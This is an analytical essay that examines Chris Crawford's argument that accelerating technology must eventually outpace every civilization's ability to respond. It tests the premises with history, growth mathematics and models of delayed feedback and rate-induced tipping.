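# Can accelerating technology outpace any civilization's ability to respond? The argument from response delays

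## The argument and where it comes from

According to the argument from response delays, every civilization that develops technology, on Earth or elsewhere, must eventually respond too late to a threat, however fast it learns to respond. The reasoning is that any system needs time to change itself when a new threat appears, and accelerating technology keeps shortening the time available. Chris Crawford, an American game designer, put the argument in this form in essays posted on his website, Erasmatazz, in August and September 2025. One of the essays, *Necessity of Adaptation* (2025), ends with the shortest version. "No system can undergo instantaneous internal modification," Crawford writes, while the time available for a response "continues reducing forever".

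Crawford has a master's degree in physics and made his career in computer games. Clash of Realities' profile *Chris Crawford* lists fifteen published games and five books, and he founded what is now the Game Developers Conference. His essays on acceleration appear on his personal site and are not peer-reviewed, and he says many of the dates and figures in them are rough guesses. The factual claims therefore need support from elsewhere. This doesn't count against the reasoning, which is short enough for anyone to check line by line.

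The *response delay* is the time from when a threat appears to when an adequate response takes effect. The *response window* is the time from when the threat appears to the last moment when a response can still prevent the harm. A *late response* is one whose delay is longer than its window.

Suppose oil catches fire in a frying pan, and the curtains will catch a minute later. A cook who gets a lid onto the pan in twenty seconds has a delay of twenty seconds and a window of sixty, and saves the curtains. If the lid is in the cellar and the trip takes two minutes, the response is late. The cook loses the curtains and maybe the kitchen, but the house may well stand, because the window for saving it is longer. Whether a response is late therefore depends on which harm it is meant to prevent, and a late response need not mean collapse. The cook could also have made an *anticipatory response*,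 one prepared or started before the threat appears, by putting the lid beside the stove before lighting it. Part of the delay would then have been over before the fire began.

### The premises and Crawford's support for them

Crawford ends the main essay of the set, Erasmatazz's *Why all advanced civilizations inevitably destroy themselves* (2025), with a seven-step argument. The more technology a civilization has, the faster it gains more, so progress always accelerates. Intelligent creatures fit their environment closely and have a limited capacity to cope with changes in it. Every civilization must therefore reach a point where it can no longer cope with its own technology and destroys itself. The species need not die out, since it can fall back to an earlier and simpler state. Crawford concludes that this resolves the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of alien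 civilizations.

Leaving aside the remarks about survival and aliens, and using the idea of delay from *Necessity of Adaptation* in place of "limited capacity", the argument has five premises:

1. Technology feeds on itself: existing technologies make new ones possible.
2. Technological progress therefore accelerates.
3. Every system has a response delay.
4. As progress accelerates, the response window shrinks until it is shorter than the delay.
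5. Lateness brings collapse.

Premises 1 to 4 imply only that responses will be late. The claim that late responses lead to collapse is a separate step, and someone could accept all four premises and still expect civilizations to survive with limited damage.

To support the idea that technology builds on itself, Crawford counts the ways elements can act on each other. Three elements can do so in 6 ways, four in 12 and six in 30. A civilization that already has farming, irrigation and the wheel can combine them into a watermill. The steam engine needed far more: the discovery, from 1643 on, that the atmosphere presses down with great force, a method for drilling long, straight, smooth holes in metal (developed for cannon, and reliable only by about 1750), automatic valves, speed governors and better boilers. His evidence that technology has sped up as a result includes a list of the main sources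 of artificial light. Four of them, from fire to the candle with a wick, appeared over nearly two million years, while another four, from the kerosene lamp to the LED, appeared within 130 years.

The counting shows that possible combinations multiply, but not that useful ones do, or that inventors keep finding them at the same rate even as the easy ones run out. Crawford's own graph of the power of the Macs he has owned flattens at the end. He argues that any single product stops improving once it satisfies people, while new kinds of product keep the total accelerating. He may be right, but a handful of chosen product histories can't establish a claim about the total. The rival possibility is *bounded change*, in which the pace of technological change levels off and response windows stop shrinking.

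The premise about delay has better support. In Erasmatazz's *Refutatio* (2025), which answers objections in advance, Crawford points out that a society has to study a new threat, find a remedy and deploy it, and each step takes time (more than a year for the Covid-19 vaccines). It is hard to imagine any civilization skipping all three.

But a delay that is never zero may still get shorter every decade. To show that the window will certainly drop below the delay, Crawford needs a stronger premise, such as a *delay floor*, a minimum response delay that no improvement can remove. The obvious objection is *adaptive speed-up*, the shortening of response delays, often through the same technology that causes the change. Faster computers, for example, create new dangers but also help people find remedies sooner.

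He comes closest to an answer in Erasmatazz's *Capacity for Change* (2025), where he argues that the ability to change quickly takes resources, so a system that maintains this ability without needing it will lose to a leaner competitor. His example is a bid to build a nuclear power plant in Nevada that includes tsunami walls, which loses because it costs more than an ordinary bid. He then imagines two animal species, one of which changes faster but needs more resources to survive. In a stable environment, the slower species wins. If conditions shift at a moderate pace, only the faster one survives, and if they shift fast enough, both die out. Each species has a *critical rate*, the rate of environmental change above which it can't keep up. If the rate of environmental change keeps rising, it must eventually pass every critical rate.

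Crawford grants that a species able to raise its own speed of change when needed is conceivable, but he thinks it implausible because "systems cannot foresee the future" and selection would weed out the unused ability before the need arose. This is the weakest step in his argument for a universal limit. It may hold for natural selection, which has no foresight, but it applies poorly to societies, which do pay for capacity that is idle most of the time, such as fire brigades. People can also see that change is speeding up, as Crawford himself does.

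He makes the case for collapse in another essay, Erasmatazz's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025). Four coins can fall in sixteen ways, and only one gives four heads, so shaking a box of coins set to four heads will almost always spoil the arrangement. He says civilizations are arrangements of this kind, and the more complex they are, the more easily a shock breaks them. He estimates that the eastern Mediterranean took about 200 years to recover from the disasters around 1200 BCE, and that Europe took perhaps 500 years to recover from the fall of the more complex Roman Empire. A modern loaf of bread depends on seed companies, diesel, spare parts, trucks, mills, bakeries, plastic bags and a payment system, and he thinks people starve if any one of these fails.

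Two recoveries are weak evidence of a trend. The coin analogy also leaves out repair, since nobody in the box turns the coins back over, whereas societies reroute trucks and rebuild mills. Even if complex civilizations are as fragile as Crawford believes, that shows only what a large enough shock would do, not that a late response would cause one.

### Two pictures of a society falling behind

In the main essay, Crawford draws two different curves for adaptation, each against the same rising curve for technology. He calls technology's growth geometric, or *exponential*, which means that it grows by a constant percentage each year and so always takes the same time to double.

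In one picture, the *fixed-lag model*, a society is always adapted to the technology of a set number of years ago. Crawford gets the number from the human life cycle. People spend the first half of their lives, until about 40, learning how the world works. In the second half they have the power to run it, and they use what they learned earlier. With a life expectancy of around 80 years, society at any moment suits the reality of about forty years earlier. His example is the American Civil War, in which generals trained under older conditions led armies in an age of railways and industry, with terrible loss of life. He insists only that there is some lag, whatever its length. On his graph, the adaptation curve is the technology curve shifted to the right, and the vertical gap between the two keeps widening.

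In the other picture, the *fixed-rate model*, a society can absorb only a set amount of change a year. Crawford thinks this model fits human nature better and gives stronger results. (At one point he writes that a society needs "a fixed number of years" for each new stress, which describes the fixed lag again, but the straight line he draws makes clear that he means a fixed rate.) His evidence is mostly personal. He and most of his older acquaintances have stopped trying to keep up, and he has learned only the basic functions of his television. On this graph, adaptation runs well above technology for most of history, as in Roman times, when change was too slow for anyone to notice. The technology curve then crosses the adaptation line and pulls away.

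Crawford treats the two graphs as versions of the same idea, but they describe different societies. With a fixed lag, society is always behind by the same number of years, and it adapts faster and faster, since in forty years it will be adapting at today's pace of technological change. If the rate of adaptation is fixed instead, society never speeds up. Only the fixed-rate society fits his remark that no civilization can change as fast as technology can.

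### Older versions

The idea that society lags behind its technology is at least a century old. William Ogburn, an American sociologist, coined the term "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He divided culture into a material part, such as machines and buildings, and a non-material part, such as customs, rules and beliefs. The material part changes quickly and the non-material part adjusts later, so the two fit poorly in the meantime. Cars, for instance, arrived well before the wider roads and traffic rules that suited them. Ogburn also held that inventions accumulate exponentially, which is the starting point of Crawford's argument, but he did not reach Crawford's conclusion. He saw a lag as a period of adjustment, and nothing in his account requires the next one to be fatal.

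In 1959 the sociologist C. Wright Mills objected that describing a change as a cultural lag presents a judgment about which changes ought to have happened as a plain statement about timing. His objection also applies to later versions of the argument, because the phrase "adequate response" in the definition of delay contains a similar judgment. The remedy, as with the frying pan, is to say which harm the response is supposed to prevent.

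Alvin Toffler, writing with his wife Heidi, shifted the focus from institutions to individual psychology. *Future Shock* (1970) describes the stress and disorientation of people who live through too much change in too little time. Crawford had not read it when he wrote his main essay. In Erasmatazz's *Future Shock* (2025), he acknowledges with some surprise that Toffler's book anticipated much of his case, including the phrase "technology feeds on itself". Toffler wanted societies to regulate the pace of change, so he was warning about a problem he thought they could avoid.

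The version closest to Crawford's graphs comes from Astro Teller of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. Teller drew it for the journalist Thomas Friedman, who printed it in *Thank You for Being Late* (2016). WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman* describes the graph as showing the rates of human adaptation and technological change over time, with technology now ahead. Friedman attributes the gap to more particular events than Crawford does. In a talk on the book in January 2017, he said that physical technologies took off around 2007, the year of the first iPhone, just as the financial crisis froze the "social technologies" of political reform and regulation that should have kept pace. A gap with that kind of cause can close again, and Friedman, who calls himself an optimist, recommends lifelong learning to help close it.

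Gizmodo's *I Swear to God This Is a Real Graph* ridiculed the graph for not defining technology, its rate of change, or human adaptability, though the reviewer admitted to not having read the book. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to Crawford's graphs. Two curves can only cross if they measure the same thing, and nobody has given a unit that measures both a society's adaptation and its technology. Comparing the delay with the window avoids this problem because both are lengths of time.

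Crawford's earlier attempt, Erasmatazz's *The Threat of Acceleration of Technological Progress* (2024), did use lengths of time, but different ones. It compared how long successive inventions took to spread: about 25 years for home computers to reach half of American homes, seven years for the Internet, six for smartphones, and 15 months for ChatGPT to gain 180 million users. Each figure measures spread differently (by households, share of telecommunications traffic, people, and a raw count of users), so the series is weaker than it looks. A short adoption time also doesn't imply a short window, because a product can spread in a year and do its harm over thirty.

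Toffler warned humanity of this danger, and in 2025 Crawford extended the claim to any civilization in the universe. He calls the limit on every civilization's ability to restructure itself a postulate, and he concedes that Toffler's arguments are more solid than his own because they are empirical. He says that experience on Earth could never be adequate evidence for a claim about all civilizations, and that his argument rests instead on general principles of how systems work.

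### Which evidence bears on which premise

Crawford is right that no number of cases from Earth could prove the universal claim, but they could count against it, since a premise that fails here doesn't hold everywhere. Whether acceleration and a positive delay are enough to make a late response inevitable is a mathematical question that observation can't settle. Long-run data on inventions and output can help test the premise that progress accelerates and will keep accelerating. Attempts to hold a technology back also help test this premise, because his argument requires restraint to fail. He uses an imaginary planet named Ludd to argue that some faction would always break the rules.

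The most direct evidence on delays is the record of how long past societies took to deal with dangers such as car accidents, and especially whether those times have been getting shorter. Experiments with microbes and with people can establish whether critical rates exist in systems simple enough to control, though such systems are very different from a civilization. Markets and computer networks provide one of the few direct tests of whether late responses lead to collapse. Machines there already act faster than any person can intervene, so human responses are sometimes too late, and researchers can study what happened next.

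The absence of visible aliens is the only evidence that concerns more than one civilization. It bears on the argument's conclusion but not on any individual premise, and we would also see no aliens if civilizations died of something else or had almost never arisen.

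## What follows from the premises and what does not

In Erasmatazz's main essay, Crawford concludes from the widening gap on his fixed-lag graph that every civilization must eventually fall too far behind its technology to cope. The gap does widen, but it is the difference between two levels, and their ratio is much less alarming.

Suppose technology doubles every 25 years and society is always adapted to the technology of 40 years earlier. If technology is at 100 today, society is adapted to a level of about 33, a gap of 67. A century from now, technology will be at 1,600 and society will be adapted to a level of about 530, a gap of more than 1,000. The gap will be sixteen times as large, but technology will still be about three times the level society is adapted to.

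The same holds for any exponential growth. If technology grows at a continuous rate g and the lag is D years, the ratio is always e^(gD), where e is about 2.718. Equivalently, the ratio is 2 raised to the number of doublings in the lag. If technology doubles every 25 years, a 40-year lag contains 1.6 doublings and the ratio is about 3. If it doubles every five years, the same lag contains eight doublings and the ratio is 256. That society is in far more trouble, but its ratio doesn't change over time either.

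The ratio also determines which responses will be late. Suppose a threat appears at one level of technology and becomes harmful once technology has grown by some factor. With a 25-year doubling time, a threat that becomes harmful after one doubling has a window of 25 years, so a society with a 40-year delay responds too late. A threat that becomes harmful only after tenfold growth has a window of 83 years, so the response arrives about four decades before the harm. Society is late for threats whose factor is smaller than the ratio. Since the ratio never changes, society is late for the same kinds of threats in every century, and if it could live with them in the past, nothing in this model implies that it can't do so in future.

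Crawford could answer that the same ratio does more damage at a higher level of technology, since generals whose ideas are out of date by a factor of three will lose more people with hydrogen bombs than with muskets. That may well be right, but the fixed-lag graph doesn't show how much harm a late response does.

### When growth is faster than exponential

The ratio depends on the average growth rate over the lag, so it can rise without limit only if the growth rate does. Crawford's exponential curve has a constant growth rate, but his premise about combinations suggests faster-than-exponential growth.

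*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) analyzes a model in which every pair of existing inventions is equally likely to produce a new one. Doubling the number of inventions roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next ones take 20, 10 and 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years. This is *hyperbolic* growth, and the date at which the total would become infinite is a *singularity*.

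In hyperbolic growth, the level of technology is a constant C divided by the time left until the singularity. With s years left the level is C/s, and D years earlier it was C/(s + D), so it has grown by a factor of 1 + D/s. For a society with a 40-year lag, this factor is 1.1 when 400 years are left, 2 when 40 are left, 11 when four are left and 41 when one is left. In this case society does fall behind without limit, as Crawford says.

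Crawford doesn't need a singularity for this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) is a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build better AI systems. It describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. For example, successive doublings might take 40, 20, 13, 10 and 8 years, which is 40 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The doubling time eventually drops below any given length, but the sum of the doubling times has no limit, so technology never becomes infinite on any date. Growth of this kind is called *doubly exponential*. Ord notes that economists usually use an equation in which the speed of progress is proportional to capability raised to some power. That equation leaves this class out, because any power above 1 produces a singularity. Under doubly exponential growth, the fixed-lag ratio still eventually exceeds any given number.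 So Crawford needs a growth rate that rises without limit, which is a weaker condition than a singularity but a much stronger one than acceleration.

His premise about combinations doesn't guarantee even that. Solé and colleagues also let inventions go out of date, since few new devices build directly on a machine from 1750. If the chance of using an old invention falls exponentially as newer ones accumulate, inventors work with a roughly fixed stock of recent inventions. Growth then looks hyperbolic at first but later becomes linear. If the chance falls more slowly, following a power law with exponent γ, Solé and colleagues find a singularity only when each new invention combines more than 1/(1 − γ) earlier ones. For pairs, this means γ must be below one half. Under linear growth, a society with a fixed lag stays behind by the same amount, but the ratio falls towards 1, so the society catches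 up in relative terms.

### When society can absorb only so much

In the fixed-rate model, Crawford's conclusion follows from ordinary exponential growth. Suppose people create one unit of new technology this year, the yearly amount doubles every 25 years, and society can absorb eight units a year. Society keeps up for 75 years. Then the yearly amount passes eight and a backlog builds. Twenty-five years after the backlog begins, society would need 11 years to clear it, even if all invention stopped. At 50 years it would need 58, and at 75 it would need about 177.

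Getting faster helps surprisingly little. A society that can absorb 16 units a year puts off the crossing by only 25 years, and every further doubling of its capacity buys another 25. (Crawford's graph places the crossing later, because his straight line lets a society build up adaptation in advance. If both totals start from zero, they cross after about 120 years instead of 75. But people can't get used to most machines before anyone has invented them, so 75 seems the better figure.)

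In this model, technology can outpace society without accelerating. In his 2017 talk, Friedman compared the technological jump of 2007 to a moving sidewalk that suddenly went from 5 miles an hour to 50. A sidewalk that stays at 50 is no longer accelerating, but a society that can only manage 10 falls further behind every hour. That society could keep up with technology that advances at a steady 9 miles an hour.

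The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that society never gets faster. If its capacity to absorb change grows by the same percentage each year as technology does, the crossing never happens. Crawford's evidence for a fixed capacity is about individuals, and an individual's limit isn't necessarily a society's. A society can train more specialists, for instance, without anyone having to learn more.

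### Adding and multiplying

The two models disagree because they treat the same growth differently. With a doubling time of 25 years, technology takes 25 years to go from 1 to 2, from 100 to 200, or from 1,000 to 2,000. Adding one unit also takes 25 years at level 1, but about four months at level 100 and 13 days at level 1,000. Multiplying technology by a factor m takes ln(m)/g years at every level, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding an amount a to a level T takes ln(1 + a/T)/g years, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

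Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, draws a similar contrast for the number of people on Earth. He looks at how long the population would take to multiply by e if its growth rate stayed where it was. Under exponential growth the answer is always the same, so no moment in history is special. Under hyperbolic growth it equals the number of years left until the singularity, so it is 300 years when 300 are left and 200 when 200 are left. (The population actually gets there sooner, because its growth rate keeps rising.)

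| How technology grows | Ratio for a society with a fixed lag | Time to double | Time to add a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | Falls towards 1 | Gets longer | Constant |
| Exponentially | Constant | Constant | Shrinks towards zero |
| Doubly exponentially | Grows without limit | Shrinks towards zero | Shrinks towards zero |
| Hyperbolically | Infinite at the singularity | Zero at the singularity | Zero at the singularity |

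If growth is exponential, whether response time shrinks depends on whether a new threat appears each time technology grows by a fixed factor or each time it grows by a fixed amount. An engineer who picks an encryption key that would take a thousand times today's computing power to break gets about ten doublings of warning, however powerful computers already are. That warning time stays the same as long as the doubling time does. By contrast, a safety agency that must test every new chemical separately has less time for each one every year, because the number of new chemicals keeps rising.

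Crawford assumes that accelerating progress automatically shrinks the windows for response. That inference is at least plausible for threats like the chemicals, but for threats like the broken key it holds only if growth is faster than exponential, which has to be checked against the historical data.

### A window can shrink forever and stay open

Even if every window does shrink, it doesn't follow that some response must come too late. Erasmatazz's *Necessity of Adaptation* draws this conclusion without an intermediate step. For example, if the nth threat has a window of 1 + 1/n years, the first four windows are 2 years, 18 months, 16 months and 15 months. The windows shrink forever but never get down to one year, so a society that always responds in eleven months is never late.

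The argument has a similar gap on the response side, because a delay that is never zero can still shrink toward zero. For example, a delay of 1/n years eventually drops below a day, a minute and a second as n grows.

To make the argument valid, he needs stronger versions of both claims. The windows must eventually become shorter than any given length of time, and there must be a delay floor, a minimum time that every response takes. For example, if every response takes at least a week and windows eventually last less than a week, some response will be late. *Adaptive speed-up* is an objection to the delay floor, and *bounded change* is an objection to the claim that windows shrink towards zero.

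A delay can have a floor because it is the sum of several parts. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), for example, treats the wait before new rules start to apply and the years they take to spread through society as separate quantities. Faster computers might speed up the spread without shortening the wait. If a ten-year delay consists of nine years of paperwork and a safety trial that has to follow people for one year, no reform of the paperwork can bring the delay below one year.

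### Windows and delays that both change

When the delay and the window both change over time, a response is late if the delay is longer than the window at that time. So this has to be true at every date, and general trends aren't enough to show it.

In this example, the window is 50 years today and halves every 20 years, and the delay starts at 10 years. The table shows three possible delays and, in the last column, a window that can't fall below 2 years. All figures are in years.

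| Year | Window | Constant delay | Delay that halves every 20 years | Delay with a 1-year floor | Window with a 2-year floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 60 | 6.3 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 80 | 3.1 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 120 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

If the delay stays at 10 years, responses become late once the window has shrunk to a fifth of its original length, which happens after about 46 years. If the delay also halves every 20 years, the window stays five times as long as the delay and no response is ever late. But that would require society to respond in under four days by year 200, and it is hard to imagine any legislature or vaccine trial moving that fast.

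If the delay has a floor of 1 year and only the 9 years above it halve every 20 years, responses become late after about 107 years. The speed-up postpones this by 61 years compared with a constant delay, but because of the floor it can't do so indefinitely.

In the last column, the window consists of 2 years that never shrink and 48 that halve every 20 years. It always exceeds the delay with a 1-year floor by more than a year, so society is never late, even though its windows shrink forever and its delay never reaches zero. Every premise Crawford states about windows and delays is true in this case, but his conclusion is false.

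Neither objection automatically defeats the argument, however. If the delay halves every 25 years instead of every 20, with no floor at all, the window still drops below it after about 232 years, when both are down to roughly six days. Delays therefore have to shrink about as fast as windows do, for as long as windows keep shrinking. Whether they have done so is a question for the historical record. A floor on the window doesn't help if it is too low. A society with a constant 10-year delay is late after about 52 years even if its windows never fall below 2 years.

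Comparing the two floors isn't always enough. Suppose the delay starts at 40 years and has a 1-year floor, but the part above the floor takes 40 years to halve. Set against the window with the 2-year floor, this society is late from about year 14 to about year 210 and on time ever after. Whether it is still around in year 210 depends on what two centuries of late responses did to it. (The comparison also leaves out responses that arrive in time but overshoot, a familiar problem in systems with delayed feedback.)

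### Why a window might have a floor

People usually expect change to be bounded because nothing in a finite world grows to infinity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) discusses the view that a singularity in a growth model is a sign that growth must slow down before the date arrives. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* compares such growth to a coin spinning on a table, which goes round faster and faster as it settles. In theory the coin would go round infinitely many times before it stopped, but friction ends the process first. The coin does accelerate until then, so the comparison also partly supports Crawford. Windows could shrink for a long time before anything like friction set in, and drop below the delay in the meantime.

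Yakovenko fits a hyperbolic curve to world population since 1700, with a singularity in 2030, and then rounds off the singularity by changing the formula so that population peaks that year instead. With the new formula, the time population would take to multiply by e at its current rate never falls below 64 years. He notes that this is about the length of a human life, and suggests that hyperbolic growth breaks down once its timescale gets that short. If technology followed a curve of the same shape, a society with a 40-year lag would never be behind by more than a factor of about 1.8.

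Population isn't technology, and *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* raises the possibility that hyperbolic growth has moved from the number of people to "human potential", though it concedes that this is difficult to measure. This idea resembles Crawford's claim that single products level off while the total keeps accelerating, and it is just as hard to test. A limit could also be deliberate. Koh (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, proposes a legal cap on how fast a technology may increase, adjusted as people learn more about its dangers.

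### Inventors have delays too

A more basic objection uses Crawford's own premise. If every system needs time to change, so does the system that produces new technology, because someone has to study a problem, build a prototype, find money and set up a factory. If the time a society needs to respond has a minimum, the time its inventors need should have one too. In that case invention can't keep speeding up forever, and windows stop shrinking for the same reason that delays do.

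Ord makes this point precise using the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the loop from one system to the better system it helps to build. He shows that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time approaches zero, no matter how large the improvement is in each round. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end roughly when the generation time can't get any shorter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists some things that might slow the cycle in AI research, including experiments, hardware production and decisions within organizations, so speeding up a single task doesn't necessarily shorten the whole cycle.

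The objection weakens one of Crawford's better examples. In Erasmatazz's *Refutatio*, he imagines terrorists who use AI to design a lethal virus and then release a new one whenever the world has dealt with the last, so that everyone else is always a step behind. But the terrorists also need time to design and test each virus. If both sides have a floor on how fast they can act, the defenders could be behind by the same number of months every time, which is terrible but doesn't get worse. To show that the problem grows, Crawford has to explain why the defenders' floor would be higher. He could say that a laboratory can release something without anyone's permission, while a response often needs the cooperation of millions of people. I think he would be right about many threats, but this is a claim about human societies, and it would need a separate defence for every other civilization.

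The best reply to the symmetry objection is that invention can run in parallel. A thousand laboratories that each take five years to develop a technology can together release 200 a year, or about one every two days, without any of them working faster. Ord's result allows for this, because a fixed generation time limits how often rounds of improvement can happen but not how much each round produces.

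Threats can arrive at short intervals and still each leave a long window for response. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the case in which important changes to AI systems arrive faster than anyone can assess them and respond, but they stress that this alone doesn't show that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and developers can hold back a system until a response is ready. Responses can also run in parallel. If a new threat appears every two days, each has a window of ten years, and each response takes five years, then about a thousand responses will be under way at once and all of them will finish in time.

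Delays can grow when all those responses have to pass through something a society can't easily multiply, such as a parliament. If a parliament can deal with ten threats a year and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a year. After 30 years, 60 threats are waiting, and a new one waits six years before anybody starts work on it. The delay rises without limit even though the window is constant and each law takes no longer to write. This is the fixed-rate model with parliamentary time in place of people's ability to cope, and Crawford's conclusion follows without a delay floor or a singularity.

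How likely technology is to outpace a civilization's ability to respond depends on where the bottlenecks are. Parallel invention has bottlenecks too. In the growth models that Ord builds on, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many discoveries, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. A parliament also doesn't have to pass a separate law for every invention. One rule requiring companies to test new drugs before selling them covers drugs that nobody has thought of yet, although someone still has to test each drug.

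## Mathematical models of systems that respond late

Comparing a delay with a window treats a response as a single act, but many responses are continuous. A central bank keeps adjusting its interest rate, and a regulator keeps tightening or relaxing its rules, each time using information that is some months old. In systems like these, a late correction can do harm even when nothing around them is accelerating.

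### Correcting with old information

Suppose the water in a shower takes ten seconds to travel from the tap to the shower head. The bather turns the tap at a speed proportional to the error they feel. If x is the error in the temperature of the water leaving the tap, Δ is the delay and b is the strength of the correction, then

x'(t) = −b x(t − Δ).

Here x'(t) is the rate at which the error changes. The minus sign means the bather acts to counter the error, and x(t − Δ) means they are responding to the error as it was Δ seconds ago.

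Suppose the water starts ten degrees too cold and b is 0.1 per second, so the bather warms it by one degree a second. After ten seconds the water leaving the tap is at the right temperature. But the water reaching the bather left the tap ten seconds earlier and is still ten degrees too cold, so the bather keeps turning the tap. When water at the right temperature arrives, the water leaving the tap is five degrees too hot. The bather then overshoots by less in the other direction, and the swings die away. If b is 0.2, the temperature at the tap swings from ten degrees too cold to 15 too hot and then to about 21 too cold, and each swing is larger than the last.

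*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) proves that the error settles to zero only if bΔ is below π/2 (about 1.57). At π/2, the error oscillates forever with a period of four times the delay. To avoid any overshoot, the corrector must act much more gently, keeping bΔ at or below 1/e (about 0.37).

A system with a long delay can still be stable if it corrects errors slowly enough. With a ten-year delay, a society that corrects more than about 16% of the reported error each year will make its problem worse. To avoid overshooting, it must correct less than 4% a year.

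### Following a moving target

Gentle correction is costly when the target moves. Suppose the boiler is failing, so that the water gets colder by v degrees a second unless the bather turns the tap. If x now counts the degrees by which the water is too cold, the equation becomes

x'(t) = v − b x(t − Δ).

The error stops changing when the correction bx equals the drift rate v, which leaves a standing error of v/b. Stability requires b to be below π/(2Δ), so the standing error is more than 2vΔ/π, or about 64% of the drift during one delay. If the correction must never overshoot, the error is at least 2.7 times the drift during one delay. If a problem grows by one unit a year and the delay is ten years, any stable correction leaves at least about 6.4 units of it, and one that never overshoots leaves at least 27.

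This gives Crawford's argument a real penalty for slowness, an error proportional to both the delay and the speed of change. But the error stays constant as long as the speed of change does. If the target grows exponentially, the error is a fixed share of the target, similar to the constant ratio in the fixed-lag model.

The penalty also applies only to a corrector who knows nothing except the old error. A bather who remembers how far they have turned the tap in the last ten seconds, and who knows how fast the boiler is failing, can calculate the present error by adding the drift since then to the old error and subtracting the corrections already on their way. If they respond to the present error and add a steady turn of the tap to cancel the drift, the equation becomes x'(t) = −b x(t), which contains no delay, and the error goes to zero however strong the correction is. This anticipatory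 response works even though the bather's information is as old as before.

Correcting for the drift in advance requires a good forecast. If the bather misjudges the drift by w, the error settles at w(Δ + 1/b), which is always more than wΔ. The delay therefore still causes error, but only from the part of the change that nobody foresaw. Governments can foresee an ageing population decades ahead, but not the side effects of an untested chemical.

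Engineers have another remedy that needs no forecast. They let the correction build up for as long as the error lasts. With suitable settings, this removes the standing error caused by a steady drift, but some error remains if the drift keeps speeding up.

### When people react to the response

People change their behaviour in response to rules. Itkin, an independent researcher, models a population in which some people break the rules because they benefit from it, while an institution punishes them. The probability of punishment depends on how many people were breaking the rules some time ago. It rises from low to high around a threshold number of rule-breakers, and the parameter k measures how sharply it rises.

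Without a delay, the population settles at a mix where the expected punishment exactly cancels the gain from breaking the rules. With a delay, this mix is stable only if the delay is shorter than

Δ_c = π / [2 k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)],

where a is the gain from breaking the rules, C is the cost of being punished and x* is the share of rule-breakers in the stable mix. This is the same limit as in the shower, since everything multiplying the 2 in the denominator is the strength of the correction, b. In Itkin's worked example, with a = 2, C = 7 and k = 10, the critical delay is 0.47 units of time. Doubling k to 20 cuts it to about 0.25. An institution that switches abruptly from tolerance to crackdown can afford much less delay than one that tightens gradually.

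Itkin also proves that the swings don't keep growing once the delay passes the critical value. Just above it they are small, and they settle into a cycle of constant size, with society alternating forever between laxity and crackdown. Within the model, this is evidence against the premise that late responses bring collapse. But a repeating cycle is little reassurance if something irreversible happens at its peak.

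To see whether the effect survives in a less tidy setting, Itkin simulated 240 agents in six loosely connected communities for 500 time steps, with 50 runs for each setting. Each agent chose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour, and the agents came in three types:

- Fixed-policy agents chose at random, with probabilities that never changed. None of their runs ended in what Itkin calls runaway, at any delay.
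- Reactive agents followed a simple rule based on the latest alarm signal and had no memory of past punishment. Without a delay all their runs were stable. At a delay of three steps 62% ran away, and at delays of eight steps or more 96% did.
- Learning agents kept a running estimate of how well each action had paid off in the past. Their runaway rate rose from 10% with no delay to 66% at a delay of 20 steps.

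The fixed-policy agents are safe because they ignore the institution, so the delay has no feedback to disturb. The learning agents do better than the reactive ones because they remember earlier punishments and don't exploit every lull. When Itkin held the delay at 15 steps and made the institution's response sharper, runaway among learning agents rose from 16% to 64%, which is consistent with the formula.

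"Runaway" is a strong word for what happened. A run counted as runaway if radicals exceeded 40% of the population at any point in its second half, and in those runs their average share never rose above 30%. With a 50% cutoff, the percentage of runs counted as runaway for reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps falls from 96% to 64%, though the order of the three types stays the same. The time steps don't correspond to any number of weeks or years, and Itkin describes the underlying equation as "a caricature, not a forecast". Delay doesn't destabilize every model of this kind. Itkin cites 2012 work by Iijima on a class of models in which the mix stays stable however long the delay is.

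In a last experiment, Itkin gave the institution a regulator that learned how much force to use. Runaway fell from 32% to 20% of runs, which could be chance with so few runs, and milder oscillation rose from 32% to 40%. Itkin argues that a regulator who sees the same stale signal as everyone else can't anticipate. That seems too pessimistic as a general claim, because the bather with the failing boiler also has only stale information, yet can anticipate by keeping track of corrections that haven't arrived yet and knowing how the system behaves. For a real regulator, the hard part is knowing how the system behaves, since people are less predictable than boilers.

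### Rates of change that a system can't follow

A system may be able to tolerate a standing error, but in many systems the correction only works near the target. For example, a magnet moving under a tray of honey can drag a paper clip through the honey. The clip trails behind the magnet at the distance where the pull balances the drag of the honey. If the magnet moves faster, the clip trails further behind, and a magnet's pull fades with distance. Above a certain speed, the pull is too weak at every distance for the clip to keep up. This happens even though there is always a spot above the magnet where the clip could rest.

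This is *rate-induced tipping*. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish it from tipping caused by random shocks and from tipping caused by the resting place disappearing or becoming unstable. In their simplest model, the system's lag behind the target equals the target's speed divided by the rate at which the system recovers from a disturbance. The system tips when the lag exceeds a fixed distance, which they call the tipping radius. With a single variable, the critical rate is therefore the tipping radius multiplied by the recovery rate.

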